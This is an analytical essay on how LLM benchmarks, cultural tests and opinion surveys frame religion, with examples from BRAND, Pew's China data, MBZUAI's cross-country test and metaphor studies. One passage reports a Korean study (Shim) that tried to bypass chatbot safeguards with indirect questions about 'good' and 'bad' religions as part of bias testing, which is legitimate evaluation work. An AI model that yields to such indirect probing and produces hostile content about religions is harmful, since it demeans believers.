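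Israelsen and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that religions differ in how exclusive they are and in what they demand, and that some do not accept new members, so a response that discourages a would-be convert may reflect a real constraint. Their scoring does not adjust for these differences. The 14 groups do not include the Druze, who accept no converts, or Shinto or Yoruba religion, where belonging often depends on family or place. The researchers leave "tribal and folk religious traditions" to future work.

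The design worked poorly when a model suggested keeping two traditions at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming a Bahá'í would be a spiritual evolution and not a rejection of the past. Israelsen and colleagues say the human raters took such answers as strong encouragement, because the user would gain new beliefs, while the LLM judge took them as discouragement, because the user would keep the old ones. But their figures show the opposite for this answer, which the judge scored 7 and the human raters scored 5.7 on average. Whichever account is right, a scale from "discourages" to "encourages" has no natural place for advice to practice both traditions, as Japanese families who use both shrines and temples have done for generations without converting.

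In the same interview, David Zvi Kalman raised the general objection with Wingate, asking how comparable these groups are when Judaism is an ethnicity as well as a religion. Wingate agreed that the point was important but thought such complexities were "probably beyond the scope of our work". He hoped that models would represent each group as it would want others to see it. This emic standard is demanding, and CEFE-AI has not yet published a test of it.

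### Rules of conduct in four religions

*Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents BRAND, a dataset from BRAC University in Bangladesh. It contains 2,417 "norms" of conduct from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, in Bengali and English. Examples include not charging extra on a loan and agreeing the amount of *mahr*, the groom's gift to the bride in a Muslim marriage. The researchers marked each norm as Expected, Normal or Taboo, and as either specific to one religion or general.

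Five models performed three tasks: labelling a norm within a named religion, naming the religion a specific norm belongs to, and recognising that a general norm is shared. In Bengali, every model matched at least 92% of the Islamic norms to Islam, but none matched more than 61% of the Buddhist norms to Buddhism. In English, the models did better on Buddhism and Christianity.

In the third task, when a model wrongly treated a shared norm as specific to one religion, it had to name that religion, and its choice depended on the language. The paper's title refers to this result.

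| Model | Shared norms recognised, Bengali | Errors naming Islam, Bengali | Shared norms recognised, English | Errors naming Islam, English | Errors naming Christianity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 76% | 96% | 43% | 29% |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 97% | 46% | 91% | 43% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 89% | 64% | 12% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62% | 57% | 97% | 42% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 57% | 98% | 28% | 39% |

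Some of these percentages rest on very few answers. The dataset has 777 general norms, and Gemini made only about seven errors in Bengali, so its 57% represents four answers. Hossain and colleagues emphasize that none of Gemini's errors named Buddhism and interpret this as a learned exclusion, but seven answers are too few to support that interpretation. Gemma's figures are more reliable because they rest on about 90 errors in Bengali and over 270 in English, and they show a marked shift from Islam to Christianity. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

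The researchers asked the models whether a norm is "Expected", "Normal" or "Taboo", defined by what people encourage, tolerate or discourage, and not whether anything is a sin, despite the paper's title. They call eating beef "sinful" for Hindus in their discussion, but the models never had to apply that word to all four religions. This was a good choice, because "sin" suggests an offence against God, which would be an odd description of breaking a Buddhist precept.

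The three labels still lose distinctions that insiders draw. Islamic law traditionally sorts acts into five classes: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden. BRAND's "Expected" would have to cover both the daily prayers, which are obligatory, and extra prayers, which are only recommended. Lay Buddhists usually describe the five precepts as training they undertake, and "Taboo" conveys little of that. The dataset may also contain some of the categories it would need to detect, because ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated about 70% of the norms. One of the prompts asked what to do and what not to do in Islam, which will lead a model to describe the religion as a set of rules. Two graduates in religion and culture checked the entries for accuracy, but an accurate norm can still be an odd way to describe a religion.

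One finding comes close to conceptual framing. In English, the models correctly labelled no more than 15% of the merely permitted norms, and more than 90% of their wrong answers about these norms were "Expected". Hossain and colleagues conclude that the models make religious obligations look more rigid than they are. If they are right, the models misrepresent how a tradition works, which is different from being biased for or against it. However, "encouraged" and "permitted" are hard to tell apart, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

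The polite creed-centred model could still get everything right, because it only has to answer "Taboo" or "Hinduism", without explanation. It could correctly state every rule about beef and still begin with the Vedas and a list of beliefs when asked what Hinduism is.

### Doctrine as the measure

Several other tests would favour the creed-centred model. CEFE-AI has tracked models' accuracy on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and found that new versions do not always improve on old ones. Deseret News reports that new releases of Claude and Grok seem at first to be less accurate than earlier ones, but the consortium has not yet published this finding. In its presentation, CEFE-AI invited other faiths to help write "historical and doctrinal questions" of their own.

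This works well for Latter-day Saints, who have a founder, distinctive scriptures and a list of thirteen Articles of Faith. If a Shinto shrine accepted the invitation, its priests would have to decide what their doctrine was. They could supply questions about the date of the *Kojiki* and the parentage of Amaterasu, and the polite creed-centred model would answer them all. Questions about how to rinse one's hands would be just as easy to mark, but the invitation does not prompt them. CEFE-AI also asked its audience what AI was getting wrong about their faith, and a priest might reply that the outline was wrong.

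Another approach asks models about their own religious views, as if they were people. *Measuring Spiritual Values and Bias of Large Language Models* (2024) gave popular models questionnaires of the kind people use to explore their own outlook, and cites an online quiz called the Religious Values Test. The models' answers were quite diverse, contrary to the expectation that all the models would appear secular. The study also examined whether a model's apparent values affected how well it recognised hate speech against different groups.

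Such a questionnaire measures which statements a model endorses. The polite creed-centred model would presumably stay near the middle of every scale and appear neutral. Another weakness of the method is that it defines people's religion by the statements they agree with. Many of the people Lanman questioned in Tokyo had never thought about whether kami exist, so they might also score near the middle, close to an agnostic who has never visited a shrine.

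The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, has an AI Christian Benchmark that openly grades models' answers against historic Christian orthodoxy, which the organisation identifies with the teaching of the Nicene Creed. An answer to "Who is Jesus?" that sets Christian, Muslim and Jewish views side by side may be accurate and still lose marks, because it presents the creed as one opinion among several instead of affirming it. This is a reasonable complaint from an organisation that wants to know which chatbot will teach its members' children orthodox Christianity.

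The organisation tells readers which tradition it judges answers by and applies that tradition to questions about itself, so the benchmark is not conceptually biased under the working standard proposed earlier. But the benchmark would penalise the creed-centred model for its politeness. The model could raise its score by affirming the creed outright, and would probably lower it by describing Christianity through baptisms, funerals and the parish year.

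## What do cultural benchmarks and surveys take for granted?

General cultural benchmarks test how well a model handles ways of life in different parts of the world. Test writers must first decide what a culture consists of, and markers need a source of right answers, often an opinion survey with its own categories. The benchmarks may therefore miss a description of Shinto that follows a Christian outline, even though they might seem more likely to catch it than tests of hostility or conversion.

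### Four ideas of culture and six faults

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, sorted well-known benchmarks by the idea of culture behind them. They found four:

- **Knowledge.** Culture is a body of facts to recall. One question in CulturalBench asks what utensils the Chinese usually use.
- **Preference.** Culture is a set of shared moral, social or political attitudes. Social Chemistry 101 collects rules such as "It is expected that you report crimes."
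- **Dynamics.** Culture is what people do and say in particular situations. In one item from Moral Stories, a man is walking an energetic dog, and the model has to tell whether keeping her on the lead or letting her run respects the norm.
- **Bias.** Culture appears through stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs sets a sentence about "crafty" Jews making a plan against the same sentence about Christians.

Most of the benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference. None of the four items requires the model to explain anything, so the polite model from the discussion of religious tests, which describes every tradition through its beliefs, could do well on all of them.

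AlKhamissi and Xiao's team, which included anthropologically minded critics of the field, also marked each benchmark for six faults. The counts below are totals of those marks.

| Fault | What the designers assume | Benchmarks with the fault, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Text from Reddit, X or Wikipedia represents people in general | 20 |
| Nation as culture | Each country has one culture | 6 |
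| Annotators as representatives | A few raters can stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | A rating scale captures a moral judgement | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer is the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | A norm applies in the same way in every situation | 4 |

These counts are only a rough guide. The team describes its sample as 20 handpicked benchmarks but lists 21, and one of them, CoCo-LM, is a method of training language models. In the text, the team also criticizes BBQ for missing context, but it does not mark BBQ for this in its list.

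A benchmark question can treat a country as one culture and the most common answer as the only correct one. For example, a question about where Japanese people go at New Year might accept only "a shrine", although many go to a Buddhist temple instead, some go to both, and some stay at home.

A designer could fix all six faults and still ask only what each community believes. The team comes closer to addressing the problem of categories in one recommendation, which is to compare how people use a concept such as freedom, kinship or authority in law, religion, activism and everyday talk. A test built that way could at least show that a word serves different purposes in different settings.

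### Tests that nobody calls cultural

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that cultural assumptions also affect tests that look neutral. It cites an analysis finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge.

Their argument is stronger on how people judge quality. In Korea, a professional email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season, which an English-speaking rater might penalize as padding. Chinese and Japanese raters tend to choose the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily give high scores, so two groups can score an answer differently even when they like it equally. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that raters' cultural zone explained some of the variation in safety ratings in six datasets, beyond the usual demographic factors. They estimate that about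 10% of the items are likely to be misclassified as safe unless the raters represent enough cultures.

Good organisation is probably the criterion to worry about when raters judge descriptions of religion. An answer that covers founder, scripture, gods and beliefs in turn will look well organised to a rater whose school textbook used those headings. Even a test of writing quality that has nothing to do with religion could therefore reward creed-centred answers. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by asking raters from several countries to mark the two Shinto answers for clarity.

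### Food and religion in 170 countries

Some researchers have tried to avoid scoring models one fact at a time. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argued that AI systems need to know how cultures vary, as well as facts about particular cultures. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) turns a similar idea into a test covering eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency.

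MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the procedure. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability that it gives to each answer on a fixed list. They then calculate how closely each country's probabilities resemble every other country's. The result for each domain is a large grid of similarities, which they summarise with two numbers:

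- The *effective rank* indicates how many distinct patterns the grid contains.
- The *spectral gap ratio* indicates how far all the countries share one dominant pattern.

The effective rank and the gap both depend on the grid's eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the grid one independent pattern accounts for. The effective rank is usually defined as exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where each *p* is an eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if a single pattern accounts for everything and 4 if four patterns contribute equally. One simple measure of the gap is the largest eigenvalue divided by the second largest.

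Here is how those definitions work for four imaginary countries:

| Domain | Similarity between countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Largest ÷ second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | All identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | No limit |
| Currency | Nothing in common | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Food | Every pair half alike | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Religion | Two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

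MBZUAI gives the four domains as examples of the possible combinations. House numbers look much the same everywhere, and each country has its own currency. Food has many local patterns around shared staples. Religion has a few dominant patterns, and countries fall into separate blocks.

Anthropologists use Cultural Consensus Theory to infer shared beliefs from people's agreement with one another. Its usual rule takes a ratio above 3 between the first and second eigenvalues of the agreement matrix as evidence that informants share one culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied this rule to 20 panels, one per country, each with four characters played by the same model. Every panel passed, with a median ratio above 22. However, characters played by one model can agree almost perfectly without resembling anyone in the country.

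#### The result for food

Researchers at MBZUAI report that all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it. They conclude that models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbouring countries share.

The human comparison only partly supports this. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They put convenience foods near the least varied end, but the national dish near the most varied end, along with currency. For national dishes, then, the models' answers seem to match people's expectations. The ranking also can't show whether people think cuisines form regional clusters. And MBZUAI reports that GPT-2, an old and very small model, always treated countries as alike, which is hard to reconcile with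 all eight models treating food as unique to each country.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the measure is useful. GPT-4o played users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had scored well on cultural structure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample without knowing which model they were rating. Their rankings broadly agreed with the automated judge's, although the volunteers found the recipes repetitive. The six models were all open-weight and fairly small, so the results may not apply to the leading chatbots of late 2026.

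#### The answer list for religion

A fixed answer list matters more for religion than for food. MBZUAI calls the lists exhaustive, but a list can cover everybody and still divide them up wrongly. An example would be a list that runs from Christianity, Islam and Hinduism to "folk religion", "other" and "none".

The probabilities on such a list must add up to 1, so if a model divides Japan equally between Shinto and Buddhism, that could mean either that half the population follows each or that nearly everyone takes part in both. Japan's religious organisations together report more adherents than the country has people, which makes sense only on the second reading.

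The length of the list also limits the result, because with a standard measure of similarity, a grid cannot contain more independent patterns than there are possible answers. A list of eight religions allows at most eight patterns, while a list of currencies allows well over a hundred. If the researchers replaced "folk religion" with several hundred named traditions, and "Christianity" with its many churches, religion might look much more like food. The finding that a few world religions dominate would then partly reflect the world religions paradigm on which the list was based.

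The polite creed-centred model would do very well on this test. It would identify Poland as mostly Catholic and Thailand as mostly Buddhist, and sort countries into the expected blocks. The test could not detect that the model explains every block by what people there believe.

### How religious is China?

Survey designers have struggled with answer lists for much longer than benchmark designers have. Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) brings together results from several Chinese surveys. Government restrictions prevented Pew, an American research organisation, from running its own survey there.

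| What the survey measured | Adults in China | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Names any religion as their *zongjiao xinyang* | 10% | General Social Survey, 2018 |
| Names Buddhism as their *zongjiao xinyang* | 4% | General Social Survey, 2018 |
| Believes in Buddha or a bodhisattva | 33% | Family Panel Studies, 2018 |
| Burns incense to deities at least a few times a year | 26% | Family Panel Studies, 2016 |
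| Believes in *fengshui* | 47% | Family Panel Studies, 2018 |
| Cares whether special occasions fall on an auspicious day | 62% | General Social Survey, 2018 |
| Visited a family grave in the past year | 75% | General Social Survey, 2018 |

*Zongjiao*, the Chinese counterpart of *shūkyō*, usually means organised religion, especially the five religions the government recognises. Many people regard offerings to ancestors or a New Year visit to a temple as *xisu* (custom), and some other practices count as *mixin* (superstition). The verb *xinyang* suggests firm commitment, while *xiangxin*, the verb used in the question about Buddha, is weaker and does not imply worship.

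The gap between 4% and 33% has several causes. Only one question uses the word *zongjiao*, one uses a stronger word for belief, and the figures come from different surveys. The table doesn't show how much each difference contributes. But an account of Chinese Buddhism based on the 4% would leave out most of the people who say they believe in Buddha.

A questionnaire that Pew Research Center (2023) reprints shows how a belief-based category can get into the data. It asks, "What is your religious belief?" and lists Buddhism, Taoism, folk religion, Islam, several forms of Christianity and others. Anyone who answers "I don't believe in a religion" skips the next question, which is about how often people take part in religious activities. A woman who burns incense at a temple every month but has no *zongjiao* is therefore not asked how often she takes part. The order of the questions rests on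 the assumption that participation follows from belief.

The answer options in a survey also affect its totals. Surveys that offer "folk religion" as an answer tend to find fewer Buddhists, according to a methodological appendix from Pew Research Center. Some people who choose Buddhism from a list without that option may be choosing the closest label available.

*The measure of Chinese religions* describes a different approach, in which Chinese researchers ran experiments in three waves of the Family Panel Studies to compare questions about denominations with questions about deities. The newer questions avoid the word *zongjiao* and allow several answers. But changing the questions makes trends harder to follow. *Religion in China*, a review of the available surveys, notes that *zongjiao* identity is the only religious measure included in them consistently.

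Pew now uses that measure for its international estimates. *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (Liu, 2025) reports that it classifies 90% of China's population, or 1.3 billion people, as religiously unaffiliated in 2020. Pew's earlier method put the 2010 share at about 52%, while the new one puts it at 87%. A model trained on both the old and new figures could easily present the change in method as a collapse of religion.

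Measuring religion by practice has problems too. Some Chinese Christians visit family graves but deliberately avoid burning spirit money or making wishes to the dead. The surveys did not ask whether people saw any spiritual meaning in these visits, so counting all 75% as religious would also impose a category, this time on people who may not see their visits as religious. The question about burning incense literally referred to paying respects to Buddha, and interviewers did not ask Muslims or Christians that question.

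#### Outside mainland China

Fear might explain some of the low figures in China, because the government restricts religion and people may hide an affiliation from an interviewer. But the same pattern appears in places with much more religious freedom. *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (Evans, Cooperman et al., 2024) reports Pew's own survey of Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. In Taiwan, only 11% of adults said religion was very important to them, yet 87% believed in karma and 36% said an ancestor's spirit had visited them, according to Religion News Service.

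Fodor reported that the proportion of people with no religion ranged from 27% in Taiwan to 61% in Hong Kong. In each place, between 39% and 73% of these people believed in unseen beings such as deities or spirits, according to the chapter on beliefs from Pew Research Center (2024). In Vietnam, 48% of adults claimed no religion, but 96% had burned incense for their ancestors in the past year, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians Upend a Western Understanding of Religious Life*.

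Evans told The Christian Century that earlier results had reflected "a Judeo-Christian, Eurocentric mindset", and Pew wrote new questions to cover beliefs and practices common in Asia. These are clearly better, but "unseen beings" is still an observer's category. It groups a grandfather's spirit, a mountain god and the God of the Bible, which helps with comparison but doesn't show much about how people treat any of them.

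### When the same answer means different things

Psychologists and survey researchers call the general problem a failure of *measurement invariance*. A measure is invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait). A question that breaks this rule shows *differential item functioning*.

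Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 500 adults who are deeply involved in religious life and 500 who are barely involved. A survey asks all of them whether religion is very important to them. In Country B, the word for "religion" suggests membership of an organised body.

| People who answer "very important" | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Deeply involved | 350 of 500 (70%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
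| Barely involved | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

Country A looks five times as religious as Country B, although the two are equally involved. The question is misleading only for comparisons between the countries. Within each country, it still separates deeply involved people from the others, because they are seven times as likely to say yes.

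Researchers usually test for invariance in stages. They check whether the same questions go together in each country, then whether each question is equally strongly related to the trait across countries, and finally whether people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer across countries. Comparing national averages requires passing all three tests.

Many model researchers use the World Values Survey, but some of its questions may well not measure the same thing in every country. In Pew Research Center's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023), the share of adults who call religion very important is 3% in mainland China and 5% in Japan, against a median of 48% across 32 places. Another question asks which qualities children should learn. The Chinese version translates "religious faith" as "devout religious belief", and 1% of adults chose it, compared with a median of 35%.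 Some of the difference is probably real, but the percentages alone are not enough to determine how much.

To detect differential item functioning, researchers compare people with the same level of a trait, which they usually estimate from the other questions in the survey. If those questions all use "religion" in the same narrow sense, they will all be off by a similar amount, and the method will flag the question about ancestors instead. It is good at finding a question that behaves differently from the rest, but it can't detect a category that every question shares.

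### Models and Asian public opinion

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used Pew's surveys to test how well models represent religious opinion in 12 countries and territories across India, East Asia, and South and Southeast Asia. They gave each model the survey questions, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, and compared those probabilities with the weighted answers of real respondents.

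Their main score, representativeness, depends on how far one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to reproduce the human ones. For a question with *N* possible answers it is

Representativeness = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

and the team averages this over all the questions. If a model put 30% of people one step too high on a four-step scale, the distance would be 0.3 and the score 90%.

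GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that models "consistently fail to accurately represent religious viewpoints", which is a strong claim to base on a drop of about five points. Their other measures hardly support it. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones, GPT-4o-mini's answers were about equally close to people's on both sets of questions, and Gemini's were slightly closer on the religious ones.

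Religion is not always the weakest subject. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini did slightly worse on a miscellaneous group of non-religious questions (89.5%).

When the team put religious questions to Gemma 3 in Sinhala instead of English, the model's divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32. For Taiwan, Llama 3.2's divergence fell only from 0.88 to 0.81, which is a very poor match in either language. However, Pew's public files give the questions only in English, so the team hired translators to put them back into the local languages. The models may therefore have been given different wording from what respondents heard, and in East Asia the choice of word for "religion" can change the result a great deal.

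#### Which questions are religious?

The team classed a question as religious if its text contained "religion" or "religious". A question about karma or about burning incense for ancestors therefore counts as non-religious unless it includes one of those words. Pew wrote its new questions for Asia because the older vocabulary missed such beliefs and practices. The keyword rule again excludes them, so the higher "non-religious" scores may be based partly on questions about some of the region's most typical religious activities.

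The scoring formula is similarly limited because it treats answers as evenly spaced steps. That works for a scale from "very important" to "not at all important", but not for a list of religions, where the penalty for mistaking Buddhists for Christians would depend on how far apart the questionnaire listed them.

Shankar and colleagues also ran four bias benchmarks, which do show differences in attitude. GPT-4o-mini tended to find negative scenarios about Shia and Sunni Muslims in India more plausible than positive ones, while the reverse was true for Hindus. But one item they print from ThaiCLI, a test of Thai cultural norms, asks the model to describe how people mock monks in Thailand, and the preferred answer is that no Thai person has ever mocked monks. That can hardly be true, so a model does well on this item by stating an ideal of respect as if it were a fact about everyone in the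 country.

### A model that matches the survey perfectly

Suppose a model exactly reproduced the answers to the Chinese question about *zongjiao xinyang*, with 10% naming a religion and 90% naming none. Its representativeness would be 100%. If asked whether Chinese people are religious, the same model might reply that nine in ten have no religion and therefore see no need for gods or rituals. The figure would match the survey, but the conclusion drawn from it would be wrong about the many people who burn incense or make offerings.

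A perfect match with survey responses would show that the model can predict how people answer a question, including the effects of its wording. A model whose predictions were based on a less creed-centred concept of Chinese religion might score lower. If it counted visits to temples and graves as "religious belief", it would predict far too many yes answers.

Two studies make finer comparisons with the World Values Survey, but both still rely on the survey's own questions. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied Cultural Consensus Theory to the survey in 10 countries. They found that models often failed to reach any consensus or agreed much more rigidly than people do, a fault that an average score would hide. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the internal states of three models with the survey. Countries that were closer in the survey tended to be closer in the models, even after the researchers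 allowed for geography. They describe this as agreement "with this measure and not with culture in general".

Matching several surveys at once would be more informative. A model that predicted 4% for Buddhist identity, 33% for belief in Buddha or a bodhisattva, and 75% for visits to family graves would at least distinguish among the three. A tester could then ask it to describe religion in China in its own words and check whether it still made those distinctions. Multiple-choice questions can't show this, because the person who wrote them has already supplied the categories.

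Kumbale, Dixit and Dev (2026) instead started with open-ended survey answers from people in nine countries. They identified the aspects of culture that respondents considered important and compared those priorities with the ones in models' output. This gives respondents some say over the headings. But the survey questions are still about "culture", and a Japanese family might not think to mention the shrine under that heading any more than under "religion".

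## What evidence is there that models fall back on one culture's concepts?

Few researchers have let models describe religions in their own words to see which categories they supply. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models describe religions in creed-centred terms. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of religion that address categories only briefly and from detailed studies of concepts that hardly mention religion.

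### Studies of religion that touch on categories

The closest thing to a direct test is Shim (2026), published in the Korean journal *Studies in Religion*. In November 2025, Shim tested Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Qwen in three rounds. Shim first checked completed sentences and generated images for open hostility, then scored the models' answers to 30 questions, and finally tried to bypass their safeguards with indirect questions about "good" and "bad" religions or cults. Completions linking Muslims with violence, which had been common with GPT-3, fell to almost zero. The average bias score was about 7%, which Shim considers broadly fair. However, the models' accounts of how religions developed and their interpretation of the history of science were still Western-centred.

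This is roughly what we would expect if developers had removed hostility but kept the same categories. Theories of religious development, such as Tiele's, have often ranked Christianity at or near the top. But a model could use none of these theories and still explain Shinto in terms of its beliefs, so Shim's result concerns a related but different bias.

*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025) offers incidental evidence about how language models apply the category "religion". The researchers asked models to decide whether sentences about climate contained religious language, and one model did not count "sacred earth" or "Mother Earth". The researchers call this understanding narrow because such terms have roots in Indigenous cosmologies and nature-based spirituality, even if they do not invoke an institution. The result is less clear because a climate campaigner may write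 "Mother Earth" without meaning anything religious. The researchers also gave the model examples of religious language that included doctrinal statements, which could have steered it towards a creed-centred reading.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models mostly made the people they described Christian or unaffiliated. GPT-4o-mini made 86.4% of women Christian, compared with 53.6% of men. This shows a default in the identities models assign, but not necessarily in the concepts they use, since a model that rarely makes people Hindu might still describe Hinduism well.

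Some scholars of religion assume that a chatbot needs guidance on categories. Prohl (2026), in *RelAI*, describes a seminar at Heidelberg University that gave ChatGPT a framework treating religion as a cultural practice. Prohl does not report what ChatGPT wrote without the framework, so the seminar provides no evidence of how ChatGPT frames religion by default.

### A Catholic prayer and its Jewish revision

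In 2023 Yossi Tsuria asked Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, for a prayer by a father, Joe, for his sick son, Perry. Claude 2 assumed that the family were Irish Catholics. When told that they were Orthodox Jews, it rewrote the prayer within seconds. Tsuria and Tsuria (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence’s Understanding of Religion*, took this as a sign that the model understood different religious languages well.

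The article prints both prayers in full, and they support a less flattering reading because they follow the same outline almost paragraph by paragraph. In both, Joe comes with a heavy heart, asks for strength, affirms the family's faith, asks for God's "healing touch" and appeals to the community. The Jewish version drops Jesus and the saints, adds "Hashem", a Jewish way of referring to God, and has Joe uphold "our Orthodox Jewish faith".

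The traditional Jewish prayer for the sick, the *Mi Sheberach*, is different. People usually recite it in the synagogue during the Torah reading. It calls on the God who blessed the patriarchs and usually identifies the patient by a Hebrew name and the mother's name. Claude 2 changed the vocabulary but kept the arrangement, just as a writer might try to fix the belief-based answer about Shinto by adding a sentence on shrines. But any writer asked to correct a draft will keep most of it, so it would have been fairer to request the Jewish prayer in a new conversation.

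Tsuria and Tsuria also asked Claude 2 whether Judaism is a religion, a culture or a nation. It answered that Judaism has elements of all three. Its entry on religion put creed first, beginning with "a belief in one God", but the researchers had supplied the three categories in their question. When asked about rituals, it said they connect religious beliefs with cultural practices, but it also mentioned commandments and obedience. After the researchers cited an Orthodox rabbi's objection, it brought in *halakha*, Jewish law.

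Tsuria and Tsuria asked Bing and ChatGPT controversial questions about Christianity and Islam, such as "Is Islam violent?" The answers stressed diversity and urged respect. ChatGPT's answer on violence did not cite the Quran or any other Muslim text. Tsuria and Tsuria concluded that the answers emphasized values such as pluralism over detailed explanation. The conversations were few and are now mainly of historical interest, as an early record of how chatbots answered questions about religion.

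### Six hundred metaphors

In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people reason about abstract things through metaphors, for instance by treating time as money. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) used this idea to examine whether naming a country in a prompt changes the concepts a model uses or only its imagery.

One study asked a single model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for the concepts of time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompt asked for a "culturally grounded" metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and told the model to avoid tourist clichés. A sixth, default condition named no culture. The model produced 20 metaphors for each of the 30 combinations of concept and condition, 600 in total, all in English.

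A second Google model turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is

distance(*u*, *v*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For each concept, the team averaged the 20 embeddings in each condition to find its centre, or centroid. They then checked whether the default centroid lay closer to the American one or to another country's. A randomisation test estimated how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

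The table shows which country the default was significantly closer to in each comparison. A dash means that there was no significant difference.

| Concept | US or Japan | US or China | US or India | US or Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | – | – | US (*p* < 0.01) | US (*p* < 0.001) |
| Death | – | US (*p* < 0.001) | US (*p* < 0.001) | US (*p* < 0.001) |
| Success | Japan (*p* < 0.05) | – | – | – |
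| Family | – | – | – | – |
| Freedom | – | – | US (*p* < 0.05) | Brazil (*p* < 0.05) |

The default was significantly closer to the United States in six of the 20 comparisons and to the other country in two. The remaining twelve showed no significant difference. With this many comparisons, one or two are likely to reach *p* < 0.05 by chance, so the three weakest of the eight significant results deserve little weight. In the other five, the default was always closer to the United States, but these comparisons concern only time and death.

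#### India and the clay pot

When the prompt combined India with death, 17 of the 20 outputs used the image of a clay pot shattering and the air inside it merging with the sky. This image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy which teaches that the self and ultimate reality are one. The average distance between metaphors in this group was 0.066, compared with 0.228 for the default metaphors about freedom. For China and death, most outputs described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an image from an old Chinese idiom. The metaphors for success in India were more varied, and included stepwells, hand-woven textiles and training in classical music.

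The pot is an Indian image, so the model was not falling back on a Western concept here. But it used one philosophical school to represent India, a country with some 200 million Muslims. Even for Hindus, the pot is more than a philosophical image. At many Hindu cremations, the chief mourner carries a clay pot of water around the pyre and breaks it, but the model's metaphors used the pot to express a doctrine. The request for a metaphor may have encouraged this, since a rite is not a comparison.

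The repetition also complicates the results for death. If nearly every metaphor in a group uses the same image, the group's centroid lies close to that image. In a varied group, the images partly cancel out, so the centroid is more generic. The default and American metaphors were both fairly varied for most concepts, so their centroids may be close partly because both are generic, and not because the model has an American idea of death.

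Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, on one kind of writing, in English, without human judges. The United States was the only Western country in the study, so the results cannot show whether what they call "Western defaultism" is American, European or typical of writing in English. They also suggest that the model uses a Western framework even when the prompt names another culture, but their centroid test used only prompts that named no culture. The study does not cover religion, apart from the imagery of death.

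### Trees, humans and "Indigenous ontologies"

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) investigated what models assume to exist. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. When they said they were from Iran, or asked in Persian, the style changed but the trees remained much the same. A person who thinks of a tree as part of a network of fungi and other trees might have drawn the roots first.

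They then asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard) 14 questions, once each. Five of the questions show how much probing it took to get the chatbots beyond Western accounts.

| Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|
| What views of reality might someone form after memorising all your training text? | No chatbot mentioned a non-Western philosophy |
| What about views outside Western philosophy? | Bard named Taoism and the Maori concept of *whakapapa* (genealogy); GPT-3.5 named Taoism; GPT-4 named Buddhism; Copilot discussed arguments for God's existence |
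| What is a human? | All four assumed a biological individual |
| In what ontology is this view valid? | Copilot said "Western ontology"; Bard and GPT-3.5 listed Western schools; GPT-4 mainly called the view integrative and pluralistic |
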